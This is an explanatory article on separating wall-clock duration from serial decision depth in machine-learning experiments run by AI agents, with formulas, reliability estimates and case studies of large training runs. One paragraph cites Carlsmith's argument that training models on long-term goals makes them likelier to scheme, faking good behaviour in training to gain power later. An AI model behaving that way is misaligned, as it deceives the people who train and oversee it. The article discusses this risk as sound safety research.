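# Wall-clock duration and serial decision depth in machine-learning experiments

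## Why an experiment can take weeks and need few decisions

A machine-learning experiment answers a question about a model by training or measuring it under settings that an experimenter has chosen. The question might be whether a new mixture of data improves the model's arithmetic, or whether a safety measure survives further training. The answer can take an hour or a month. Most of that time is spent on computation that nobody needs to watch, and on a busy cluster some of it is spent waiting for a free machine. The experimenter may need only a few minutes at the start to choose what to try and a few at the end to work out what the result means.

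How long an experiment takes is separate from how many decisions it needs. Wall-clock duration is the calendar time from the start of an experiment or project to its end, including waiting. Serial decision depth, a working term rather than a standard one, is the number of judgments that must be made in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before. A judgment is a choice that requires someone to interpret evidence, so a step that a fixed script can take doesn't count. A month-long experiment can have a depth of two or three, while a busy afternoon of work can have a depth of ten.

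The difference between how long an experiment takes and how many decisions it needs used to matter mainly to people planning their week. It matters more now that AI agents run experiments, because many of them work in short sessions and start each one with no memory of the last.

### The life of one experiment

A researcher starts with a question and usually a guess at the answer. They write or change a program to test it, then choose the settings: which data to use, how large a model to train, how long to train it, and how much to adjust the model at each step.

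A training run is one execution of the training program with its settings fixed at the start. The program feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it produces) to reduce the error. It repeats this step many thousands of times. Even a setting that changes during the run usually follows a preset schedule, so nobody has to adjust it by hand. In *SmolLM3*, Hugging Face's account of a small language model that the company trained and released, the size of the weight adjustments rises over the first 2,000 steps and falls linearly to zero over the last tenth of the run.

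Large runs need machines that many people share, so they first go to a job scheduler, commonly Slurm. According to its developer, SchedMD, Slurm gives a user a set of machines for a period of time, starts and monitors the work on them, and manages the queue of waiting jobs. The person who submitted a job can log off while it waits and runs.

The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume after a crash or a deliberate stop. Resuming requires more than the model's weights. In *Saving and Loading Models*, a tutorial for the PyTorch library, Inkawhich (2018) tells users to also save the state of the optimizer (the running quantities used to compute updates to the weights), and suggests adding the number of passes through the data and the latest error. The resulting file is often two to three times the size of the model.

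When training ends, an evaluation program runs the model through a fixed set of tests and returns scores. Someone then has to decide what the scores mean, which is hard partly because a search that keeps its highest-scoring candidate tends to keep one whose score was raised by luck. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a team of four AI agents that spent 104 hours improving a small language model. The agents saw signs of this problem when they retested 23 of their leading candidates. Of these, 19 had scored higher the first time than they did on average afterwards. The average gap across all 23 was 0.4 points, which is large compared with the 0.6 points added by the last stage of the winning recipe.

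| Step | What happens | Computation or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Someone picks what to find out | Judgment |
| Code | Someone writes the program; a short trial checks that it runs | Judgment, then computation |
| Settings | Someone picks data, model size, training length | Judgment |
| Queue | The job waits for free machines | Neither |
| Training | The program adjusts the weights and saves checkpoints | Computation |
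| Evaluation | A program scores the model on fixed tests | Computation |
| Reading the result | Someone works out what the scores mean | Judgment |
| Next choice | Someone decides what to try now, or stops | Judgment |

The steps that need judgment are the quick ones. *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) reports times for a system in which a language model runs the experiments. The model takes 5 to 10 minutes to choose an experiment, 10 to 20 to write, try out and launch the code, and another 5 to 10 to read the result. Training takes six to eight hours between launch and reading the result, and the language model has no part in it. Every 15 minutes, an ordinary script checks that the program is still running and that the graphics processor (GPU) doing the training is busy, and reads the last 50 lines of the log. Using the language model to check every five minutes instead would take 96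 calls over an eight-hour run, and nearly all of them would show only that training was still going on. The trial before launch lasts only about two training steps, and it stopped 18% of planned experiments that would otherwise have failed on the real machines.

Zhang puts training at 90 to 99% of a typical cycle, which seems to be a rule of thumb. Zhou and colleagues measured something close to it. Over roughly 416 agent-hours, their agents spent 87% of the time waiting on jobs and 3.6% reasoning, even though they could run several experiments at once. The median agent turn lasted four seconds, compared with 1.6 hours for a reinforcement-learning job (training by reward) and 26 minutes for a full evaluation.

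### What an agent keeps from one session to the next

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when programmers let it call tools, such as a command line or a file editor, and feed their output back to it so it can take another step. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

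At any given moment, a model can only take into account what fits in its context window, a limited span of text that holds its instructions, the output of its tools and its own earlier words. Anthropic reports that models also recall information less accurately as the text in the window grows, though the decline is more gradual in some models than in others. For both reasons, several days of training logs would be a poor use of the window.

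A session is one continuous stretch of an agent's work. When it ends, the contents of the agent's context window are lost. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Usage varies, even within Anthropic. The glossary for its Claude Science product defines a session as one conversation thread, while its *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word for the permanent log of everything that happened.

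A harness and persistent notes also make it possible to work across sessions. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that starts sessions, supplies tools and stores files. Persistent notes are files that outlast a session and record what the model tried, found and decided, for use in later sessions. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, compares such a file to lab notes and stresses the need to record failed approaches, because later sessions otherwise repeat them. The notes can be short. In Zhang's system, they consist of a project brief of at most 3,000 characters, which a person writes and the agent cannot change, and a log of at most 2,000 characters, which the agent maintains. The harness in that system clears the conversation after every cycle.

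A short-horizon agent works in short sessions and carries over only what is saved in external storage. This arrangement used to be nearly necessary for some models. Engineers at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would begin wrapping up its work early as it approached its own estimate of its context window's limit. They worked around this by clearing the window and starting a new agent with a handoff file. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't wrap up early, and the engineers switched to one continuous session, with software summarizing older parts of the conversation to save room. Short sessions are therefore increasingly a choice, and the interesting question is how much work an agent can do in them.

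In a long experiment, the agent would launch a run, record its purpose and what to check when it finishes, and stop. The scheduler would keep the run going, and when it ended, the harness would start a new session with the notes and results. Zhou and colleagues built their system so that the surrounding software manages each job, which continues if the session that started it ends. An unplanned test of the stored record came when the computing platform took back three of their four machines during the campaign, for 11 to 69 minutes each time. The agents resumed from the record on new machines. They lost 23 GPU-hours of unfinished work out of more than 3,000, plus any files that existed only on the lost machines' own disks.

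### Two projects of the same length

Two projects can each take two weeks but involve very different numbers of decisions. In one, the team chooses a recipe, starts a training run and evaluates the model two weeks later. In the other, the team does dozens of runs of a few hours each and looks at every result before deciding on the next run.

Real projects come close to both. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 384 GPUs for 24 days, or about 220,000 GPU-hours. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a 31-day campaign in which an AI agent looked for improvements to a large recommendation system. The campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours across 1,252 completed runs, with a median length of 3.5 hours including queueing and evaluation. The agent tried about seven candidates at a time, so the 1,097 runs that tested candidates (the rest measured random variation) probably made up roughly 160 iterations, and at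 each one earlier results could change what came next. Another 2,798 attempts failed or were retried, almost always because of temporary infrastructure faults, and a script can resubmit jobs after such faults.

The fixed recipe is an idealization. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a longer account of the same model, reports that the team restarted a training run after a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), in a project that trained on about eleven trillion. Someone had to monitor the run and decide to restart it. Developing the recipe also took a lot of trial and error. The playbook advises testing a promising change against the current baseline, adopting it if it helps, and testing the next change against the new baseline. Each decision depends on the one before, so a project that ends in weeks of unattended training can still have a lot of serial decision depth,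 nearly all of it from before the long run begins.

*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren et al., 2026) describes one such chain. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra was given eight GPUs and a day's budget to improve a small model at fixing bugs in real software. The agent first trained the model on demonstrations of 1,536 repairs, after which the model solved 45 of 150 validation tasks. The record of the model's attempts showed that it was using the wrong Python installation. Correcting this raised the count to 55 without further training. Expanding the training data to 4,096 repairs gave 54, with no apparent improvement, but a second pass through the same data gave 68, and the agent submitted that version.

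Some steps in this chain depended on earlier results more than others. Someone could have scheduled the larger dataset and the second pass on the first morning, without waiting for any result. But the agent found the Python fault by reading what the trained model had done. The score of 54 also needed interpreting. An experimenter in a hurry might have concluded that more data did not help and gone back to the smaller set.

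Many projects fall between these cases. *AgentJet* (2026), which describes a training framework with an automated research mode, reports that a single reinforcement-learning experiment often lasts more than 10 hours and sometimes several days. The framework's research agents typically work through two to five stages, planning each one in light of the last. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) covers about 150 jobs over about ten weeks. The median run took around two and a half hours and the longest about six days, so the project included both long waits and long sequences of short runs.

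An agent whose only memory between sessions is its notes can probably complete a two-week run with a fixed recipe, since a script can do most of the work between launch and evaluation. It is far less clear how much the agent can manage of a project made up of short, dependent runs, because every session has to continue a line of reasoning that earlier sessions began, and the notes may not hold enough of it.

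The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to scheme, that is, to fake good behavior in training in order to gain power later. He also argues that much safety research could be done without such goals. If an experiment that lasts for days doesn't require a goal that lasts for days, AI systems may not need to be trained to pursue distant outcomes to be useful for research.

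## How to measure duration and decision depth separately

Duration and decision depth can both be measured from one diagram of a project. The diagram has a node for every run and every judgment, and an arrow from one node to another wherever the second can't start without something the first produced. A judgment that launches five runs has five arrows leaving it, and a later judgment that compares the five results has five arriving. A path is any route that follows the arrows.

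Computer scientists draw the same kind of graph to see how much extra processors could speed up a program. *Parallel and Distributed Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the usual definitions, in which a program's work is its total number of operations and its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen in sequence. Depth sets the minimum running time, however many processors there are. An example in *Parallel-batched Interpolation Search Tree* (2023) has ten operations, seven of them on the longest path, so it needs at least seven steps.

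Operations can also require different amounts of work. In an example from *A Separation Logic for Parallel Time Complexity with Work and Span Credits* (2026), five calls to a function each require either *k* or 2*k* units of work. The whole program requires 8*k* + 1 units, but the path with the most work requires only 5*k* + 1. Project managers make the same calculation in days. Their "critical path" is the sequence of activities with the longest total duration, which determines the shortest time in which the project can finish (Gunther, 2011, *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds*).

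### The formulas

Each node *v* has a time *t*(*v*). A run's time is its time in the queue plus its time computing, and a judgment's time is how long someone spends making it. Each node also has a number *j*(*v*), which is 1 for a judgment and 0 for a run.

- Wall-clock duration: *T* = the largest sum of *t*(*v*) along any path
- Serial decision depth: *D* = the largest sum of *j*(*v*) along any path
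- Waiting share: *W* = 1 − *A*/*T*, where *A* is the total time during which at least one judgment is under way

The path that sets a project's duration may not be the one that sets its decision depth. For example, one branch could have a six-day training run while another has twenty quick experiments, each depending on the last.

If there is only one processor, two runs have to happen one after the other even when neither needs the other's result. The drawing then needs an extra arrow from each run to the next one on the same machine, so that the duration includes this delay. These extra arrows don't count toward the depth, because waiting for a free machine doesn't make a run depend on the earlier run's result. Leaving a result unread overnight also adds hours to the duration without increasing the depth.

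### Eighty-four runs, two ways

Suppose an experimenter has one processor and enough time for 84 training runs of four hours each. The runs take 336 hours, or 14 days, not counting time spent thinking.

In the first version, the experimenter uses each run's result to design the next. They make one judgment before the first run and one after each of the 84 runs, so the depth is 85. In the second version, the experimenter writes down all 84 settings on the first morning, starts a script that works through them, and reads the results together two weeks later. The project still takes 14 days, but its depth is 2 because the experimenter makes one judgment before the runs and one after them.

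Adding processors shortens only the second version. With 84 processors, it takes four hours. The first version still takes 14 days and leaves 83 processors idle, because no run can begin until someone has read the results of the previous one.

| How the experimenter chooses runs | Processors | Duration, training only | Depth | Waiting share if a judgment takes ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1 | 14 days | 85 | 96% |
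| One at a time | 84 | 14 days | 85 | 96% |
| Twelve rounds of seven | 7 | 2 days | 13 | 96% |
| All in advance | 1 | 14 days | 2 | 99.9% |
| All in advance | 84 | 4 hours | 2 | 92% |

The waiting share is a poor guide to depth. It is the same for a depth of 85 as for a depth of 13, and it is lowest in one of the two plans with a depth of 2. All a high figure establishes is that the judgments are short compared with the runs. (Reading 84 results at once would surely take longer than ten minutes, which would lower the last two figures a little.)

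### What counts as one judgment

Serial decision depth depends on what counts as one decision. The count of 85 comes from treating everything between the arrival of a result and the next launch as one decision. Counting reading a result and choosing the next run as separate decisions gives 168 for the same project, and including the small decisions made while writing code could give thousands. None of these counts is wrong, but a depth means little without its counting rule, and two projects can be compared only under the same rule.

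It is also debatable when a judgment "needs" an earlier result, since an experimenter may look at every score and then do what they had planned anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes the length a task requires from the length it turns out to have, because repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations. Depth can also be either required or actual. Required depth is the better measure of a problem, but actual depth is easier to measure.

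Finally, a decision that once required judgment can become a script. For example, a program can apply the rule "keep the change if the score rises by half a point". An agent that applies this rule 84 times takes 84 sequential steps, but the only judgment was the choice of rule. If the rule turns out to be bad, the experimenter made one poor judgment.

### What depth does to reliability

If each judgment has a chance *p* of being right, and errors are independent and can't be repaired, the chance that all *n* judgments are right is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per judgment, that chance is about 43% for the 85 judgments in the one-at-a-time project and about 98% for the two in the planned-in-advance project.

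The same formula gives the longest chain an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can produce very large gains in length. The chance of a perfect chain falls below one half at 69 steps with 99% accuracy per step, and at about 690 steps with 99.9%. To complete 85 judgments without an error nine times out of ten, an agent could make only about one error per 800 judgments.

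These baseline figures rest on doubtful assumptions. Using 99% for both versions makes the plan with a depth of 2 look better than it should, since designing 84 good runs without seeing any of their results is harder than designing one. Strictly, the exponent is the number of judgments that all have to be right, which equals the depth only when the project is a single chain. If seven agents each follow a separate line of work and the project keeps the best result, six can fail without harm, but if the project needs all seven results, every judgment on every line has to be right.

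Accuracy doesn't stay constant either. Wang and colleagues cite an early GPT-4 coding agent whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap may come from harder tasks, which cause more failures at every stage. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran a cleaner test by giving two open models the same synthetic problem at two lengths and comparing their accuracy on the steps that both lengths shared. In all four experiments, doubling the number of requested steps made the models less accurate on those shared first steps. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. If the same happens in research, an agent that starts each judgment afresh with short notes might avoid some of the drop, though a synthetic problem is weak evidence about real experiments.

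### Errors that a project absorbs and errors that propagate

The most important assumption is that nothing can repair an error. Suppose the experimenter tries a larger learning rate, meaning bigger adjustments to the model at each step, and the run goes badly. Going back to the previous setting repairs the error. The project loses four hours, but the other 83 runs are as useful as before.

If 1% of the proposals in the 84-run project are bad and each wastes only its own run, the expected loss is less than one run, or about 3.4 hours out of 14 days. Even if half the proposals are bad, 42 useful runs remain. Version control, which records changes to code, makes it routine to undo the bad ones. In the ten-week project in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the agent saved one code change for each hypothesis it accepted. It reversed the changes for rejected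 hypotheses but kept a record of them in its log.

Other errors propagate because later judgments build on them. An experimenter may adopt a change that scored well by luck, so that every later comparison starts from a worse baseline than they think. Or they may record that more data doesn't help when the evaluation program was actually broken, so nobody tries more data again.

A rough formula covers both cases. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each judgment and *a* the fraction of errors that the project absorbs. The chance that no error propagates through a chain of depth *D* is then (1 − *e*(1 − *a*)) to the power *D*. With an error rate of 1%, a chain of 85 judgments has about a 43% chance of propagating no error if none are absorbed, and about a 92% chance if 90% are. In a long chain, catching errors can help as much as making fewer of them. An agent that errs ten times as often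 also has about a 92% chance if the project absorbs 99% of its errors.

A typical judgment includes an interpretation of a result and a proposal for the next run. The next run automatically tests the proposal, so most bad proposals do little harm. The interpretation gets no automatic test, so a misunderstanding lasts until someone repeats the run or notices that a later result contradicts it.

Wang and colleagues model this with three states: clean, contaminated (an error is present but not yet fatal) and failed. At each step, a clean project has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated one has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If contaminated projects never recover, about 10% of all projects survive 100 steps. If contaminated projects have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% of all projects survive. The numbers are illustrative, but most of the difference in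 survival comes from the recovery rate.

Their evidence on real agents suggests that agents can recover poorly from errors even when the information they need is available. They examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 72% of those runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. When agents did respond to trouble, they usually retried or replanned, and no response fully removed the mistaken belief or faulty state behind it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover and succeed. A language model also labelled the runs, and its agreement with human labellers wasn't checked. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a project recovers from an error just because a later result contradicts it.

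### Depth is not the number of decisions, the number of tokens or METR's time horizon

A project's total number of decisions can be far larger than its depth. If seven people work on separate problems and each makes 12 dependent judgments, the total is 84 but the depth is 12, or 13 if someone then compares their results.

Tokens are an even worse guide. Wang and colleagues note that agents running a simulated vending business can use more than 20 million tokens while making only simple decisions. They also describe an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes at a simulated software company. Only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent. It renamed its own account after the colleague it was looking for, and it sent a question meant for that colleague to someone else. It then spent 81 turns waiting for an answer.

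The similar-sounding term "opaque serial depth" describes computation inside a model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines it as the longest stretch of computation between points that a person could interpret, such as the words of the model's written reasoning. A single judgment in a research project might contain many such stretches.

The time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, is the easiest of these measures to mistake for duration. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success. METR measures the length of most tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rate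 against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. One researcher at METR describes the horizon as "the amount of serial human labor they can replace with a 50% success rate". By that standard, the 84-run project is much shorter than two weeks. If each judgment would take an expert ten minutes, the one-at-a-time version requires about 14 hours of labor, and the planned-in-advance version perhaps an hour or two.

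METR's time horizon is related to decision depth. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems. But METR measures such a task in hours and doesn't count the dependent judgments in it.

The measurements have wide margins of error. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's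 time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A time horizon may not translate into a single error rate per judgment, because an agent's failure rate may change during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. The original METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had reported it as between a quarter and a sixth. Ord later concluded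 that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

Zhao proves that the curve can't settle the matter, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. METR's data contain that kind of variation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also says measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks than it has, and a chain of 85 judgments needs each to be at least 99% reliable. The value of *p* has to come from another source, preferably records of the agent doing the same kind of work.

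### Estimating both quantities from a project's logs

The scheduler's records, the transcripts of the agent's sessions and the history of changes to the code are usually enough.

1. List every run with the times at which it joined the queue, started and ended. If a script resubmitted a failed job, treat all the attempts as one run.
2. Subtract the project's first timestamp from its last to get the wall-clock duration. Don't add up the lengths of the runs. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), ten overlapping runs add up to 105.33 hours but took 11.19 hours by the clock.
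3. Mark on the same timeline every period in which a person or an agent was reading results or choosing what to do. Merge the periods that overlap, add them up and divide by the duration. The remainder is the waiting share.
4. Group the runs into rounds. Runs belong to the same round if nobody read a new result between choosing the first and choosing the last.
5. Number the judgments. The first gets 1. Each later judgment gets one more than the highest number among the earlier judgments it depends on, either directly or through the runs they launched. The largest number is the depth.
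6. Repeat the numbering, counting a dependency only where the earlier result changed the choice. Report both numbers as a range.

The last step takes some interpretation, which can change the answer a good deal. The bug-fixing project that Peng and colleagues describe has a depth of 5 as it happened. If we leave out the two choices that didn't need an earlier result (the larger dataset and the second pass through it), the depth is 3: design the runs, find the Python fault, and pick the best model.

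In the third step, the average waiting share across several agents is not the project's waiting share. Zhou and colleagues report that their four agents were working for about 9% of their combined hours. If the agents' working times were independent, all four would have been inactive together for about 69% of the campaign. That share could range from 64%, if no two agents ever worked at once, to 91%, if all four always worked at the same time.

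The duration in a log also includes any time the agent wasted. *ComputeWise* (2026) compares the time AI research agents take to reach an answer with the time a reference schedule would need for the same work. In one set of runs with the same training work, the fastest took 1.06 times as long as the reference and the slowest took 2.26 times as long. In the slowest run, the agent left all four GPUs idle for two hours between batches of training while it prepared data on a single CPU. The measured duration includes those two hours, although the experiment didn't require them.

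A quick calculation can reveal a badly wrong estimate of decision depth. The 31-day recommendation-system campaign in *MLE Agents* had room for at most about 210 runs of median length in a single chain. Its completed runs totaled roughly 5,000 hours, so an average of nearly seven ran at once, in line with the number of candidates the agent tried at a time. If each of the roughly 160 iterations counts as one judgment, using the number of candidate runs as the depth would overstate it about sevenfold.

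## What has to be decided while a training run is under way

Counting the judgments made between runs leaves out any made during a run. Zhang argues that there are none, because the language model "has nothing useful to contribute" while the program follows a preset schedule and writes its results to a log. That is close to true of the six-to-eight-hour, single-GPU runs in Zhang's own system. In published logs of larger runs, most interruptions needed no decision, but some of the runs would have ended with a much worse model if nobody had stepped in.

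### Events that a script can handle

Hardware failure is the most common problem in a very large run, and the easiest to handle automatically. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which Meta trained a 405-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 GPUs. The GPUs work in lockstep, so one failure can stop the whole job. Of the 466 stops in that period, 47 were planned, for maintenance or a change of settings, and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. Software handled the rest, and the job still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training.

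Software can recover a run from a machine fault without any information about the experiment. On the clusters that *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* describes, health checks run every five minutes and cover problems ranging from GPU errors to file systems. The scheduler removes a machine with a severe fault and reschedules its jobs immediately, but waits for jobs to finish if the fault is minor. The rescheduled jobs continue training from their last checkpoint.

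Preemption, in which a cluster takes machines back for more urgent work, has the same remedy. Marin, an open research project that publishes its training runs as they happen, began training a 32-billion-parameter model on preemptible TPUs (Google's AI chips). According to *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025), the preemptions were predictable and recovery was "nearly automatic".

An agent can also survive preemption if it doesn't run on the preempted machine. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang et al., 2026) describes a system at LinkedIn whose experiments borrow idle GPUs from production clusters. The clusters can reclaim the GPUs at any time, but the agent runs separately and keeps its files and experiment history. If the system needs a person, it sends the responsible team a chat message and pauses the task without holding any GPUs.

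A script can also stop or advance a run by following a rule that someone set beforehand. Late in training, Meta used six stages to increase the length of text that Llama 3 could handle. Training moved to the next length only after the model's scores on short texts had fully recovered and it could find every planted sentence in texts of the current length. Once Meta had chosen those two conditions, checking them at each stage took no further judgment.

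### Events that need judgment

Meta's earlier OPT-175B run, which began in November 2021, needed much more manual work. It used 992 GPUs for about two months. *OPT* (2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. For a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the bad ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. Their logbook runs to 114 pages, according to *opt 175b*, a reference page on the model. Per GPU-day, Llama 3 needed manual work about 170 times less often, though "significant manual intervention", the category used for Llama 3, is probably stricter than "manual restart".

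The other half of the OPT engineers' work was deciding how to rescue the run when training went wrong, and better automation wouldn't have removed it. Sometimes the loss, which is the training program's measure of the model's error, climbed and didn't come back down. The engineers found that they could recover by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint, and they looked for one where two internal signals still seemed healthy. They also tried a simpler optimizer, but switched back when progress stalled. The paper's plot of the learning rate over time is labelled "empirical" because the final schedule came from these rescues, not the original plan.

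Marin's 32B run is the best-documented recent example. Marin had used almost the same recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model without trouble, but at 32 billion parameters the loss kept spiking (jumping suddenly, then recovering). Outside advisers disagreed about whether this mattered. The team carried on at first because the model recovered quickly each time and was well ahead of Marin's other test models for the amount of computation used.

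The team made six attempts to fix the spikes:

1. At about step 56,400, it put a tighter limit on the gradient norm, the overall size of the correction that the program computes at each step.
2. At about step 72,200, it began to shrink any weight update much larger than the recent average.
3. It added a rule that skips such updates altogether.
4. At step 80,000, with the spikes now unavoidable, it rebuilt the optimizer's saved state and restarted. Training was stable for a few thousand steps and then relapsed.
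5. It switched to a different optimizer, Muon. The loss eventually began to rise, and the team abandoned the attempt.
6. It copied the weights from step 80,000 into a slightly different architecture, with an extra normalization step called QK-Norm in the attention layers (which relate the words in a text to one another). The loss was worse at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

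The sixth attempt looks obvious in hindsight, and other groups had already reported that QK-Norm prevents spikes. The team had considered it before launch but decided against it because the 8B model and a trial at 70B had both been stable without it. The earlier attempts were still useful because their failure suggested that the problem was in the architecture rather than the optimizer. A script could have applied any of the six fixes, but someone had to decide which to try and when to give up on it.

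A second problem appeared near the end, after the team had trained the model for 32,000 steps on a final, higher-quality mixture of data. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Test questions had got into the training data. The team had already corrected the program that prepared the data, but the cluster still held a cached copy of the old version. The contamination lowered the score because the model had learned the questions in a different format from the standard test's. Separately, the training loss had shifted abruptly near step 190,000 while the loss on held-out data stayed steady, which pointed to a fault in how the program shuffled its data. The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the final phase with a new shuffle and cleaner mathematics data, discarding about 1.07 trillion tokens of training, roughly a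 seventh of the total.

Hugging Face had to solve four problems, one after another, before SmolLM3 trained properly. Within hours of launch, training speed fell sharply because the shared storage system was evicting parts of the 24-terabyte dataset. The team copied the data to each machine's own disks, but the speed still dropped at intervals. The drops also occurred on every machine the team tested alone, which ruled out a hardware fault. They shrank when the team configured a shorter run, and this clue led the team to a data-loading program that built an ever larger index. The team replaced the program, but the new one made the loss noisier because it read long documents straight through without mixing them.

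The relaunched run went smoothly for two days. At about a trillion tokens, routine tests showed the 3-billion-parameter model doing worse than the company's older 1.7-billion-parameter model had at the same stage, although the loss curve had looked fine. A bug in how the program split the model between GPUs had started each part from the same random numbers instead of giving each its own. The team found the bug within a day, partly because it had tested nearly everything else beforehand, and restarted training. For the rest of the month, the only interruptions were occasional restarts after machine failures.

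Some decisions are made to improve the model, not to fix a problem. Meta's team saw few loss spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to correct a divergence, but it changed the data several times during the run. It raised the share of non-English text and mathematics, added more recent web pages and cut back on data it had come to consider poor. So "no interventions" in a report on a large run may mean only that nobody had to intervene to keep training stable.

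### How the counts vary

| Run | Hardware and time | Interruptions | Judgments on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 GPUs, about two months | At least 35 manual restarts, an estimated 70 or more automatic | Repeated rollbacks and learning-rate cuts, plus several experimental fixes |
| Llama 3 405B | About 16,000 GPUs, 54 days | 466, three with significant manual work | Several data changes, none for divergence |
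| SmolLM3 | 384 GPUs, 24 days | Occasional machine failures, no count | Four diagnoses, one restart after a trillion tokens |
| Marin 32B | Preemptible TPUs, then a reserved block | No count | At least ten |

The count of ten for Marin includes the six attempts to fix the spikes, two unplanned moves to different hardware, the repeated final phase and a late addition of Python code to the data. Another reader of the same log could easily count eight or fifteen.

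Hardware interruptions increase with scale. Llama 3 used about 16 times as many GPUs as OPT-175B, and its training stopped four to five times as often. The number of judgment calls shows no such pattern. The largest run in the table needed little rescuing, while Marin needed a lot on far less hardware. A talk on sam.onl (2026) lists frequent loss spikes in two other early models, BLOOM-176B and GLM-130B, so the age of the methods may matter more than the size of the cluster.

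Novelty matters, but trouble doesn't always come from a new method. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens with the Muon optimizer, which had failed to rescue Marin's run, and with a new method for balancing work among the model's parts. The run had no loss spikes. Marin's trouble came from a familiar recipe at an unfamiliar size. SmolLM3's came from a data loader that the team had never used for large-scale training and from a way of splitting the model that its predecessor hadn't needed. Both of these runs used a component that nobody on the team had tested under the same conditions. That is only a plausible reading, because there are so few runs and teams differ in how much they disclose.

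The number of mid-run decisions also depends on policy. The team behind Marin's earlier 8B model started training without knowing the best recipe and planned to change it along the way, so the run involved many such decisions by design. By 2026 the project was also taking an approach closer to the opposite. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the project published a predicted final loss of 2.252 for a 129-billion-parameter model before launching the run, and that the finished model did better than predicted.

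A team also has to keep watching for loss spikes after the first few days. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, counts loss spikes in seven runs. In the six that held the learning rate at a constant peak, between 43% and 67% of the spikes came in the first 40% of training, so they were spread over most of the run. For the largest model, 69% of the spikes in the first phase occurred on branches that the team discarded when it went back to an earlier checkpoint.

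Each of these judgments adds to a project's serial decision depth. A single long run has a depth of two in theory, but Marin's run had a depth closer to ten. Still, the decisions were days or weeks apart, and a newcomer could read the evidence for each one in logs, checkpoints and test scores.

### Starting a run, stopping and waking up

In full, the launch-and-resume arrangement sketched earlier has seven steps:

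1. The agent tests the new code in a brief dry run.
2. It submits the job to the scheduler and records what the run is for and what would count as trouble.
3. It ends its session. (In the ten-week architecture project, ending the turn after submitting a job was a fixed rule.)
4. A script checks on the job at intervals, without calling the language model.
5. The harness starts a new session when the job ends, an alarm goes off or a deadline passes.
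6. The new session reads the notes, the log and any scores.
7. The agent decides whether to let the run continue, resume it, go back to an earlier checkpoint, abandon it or launch the next one.

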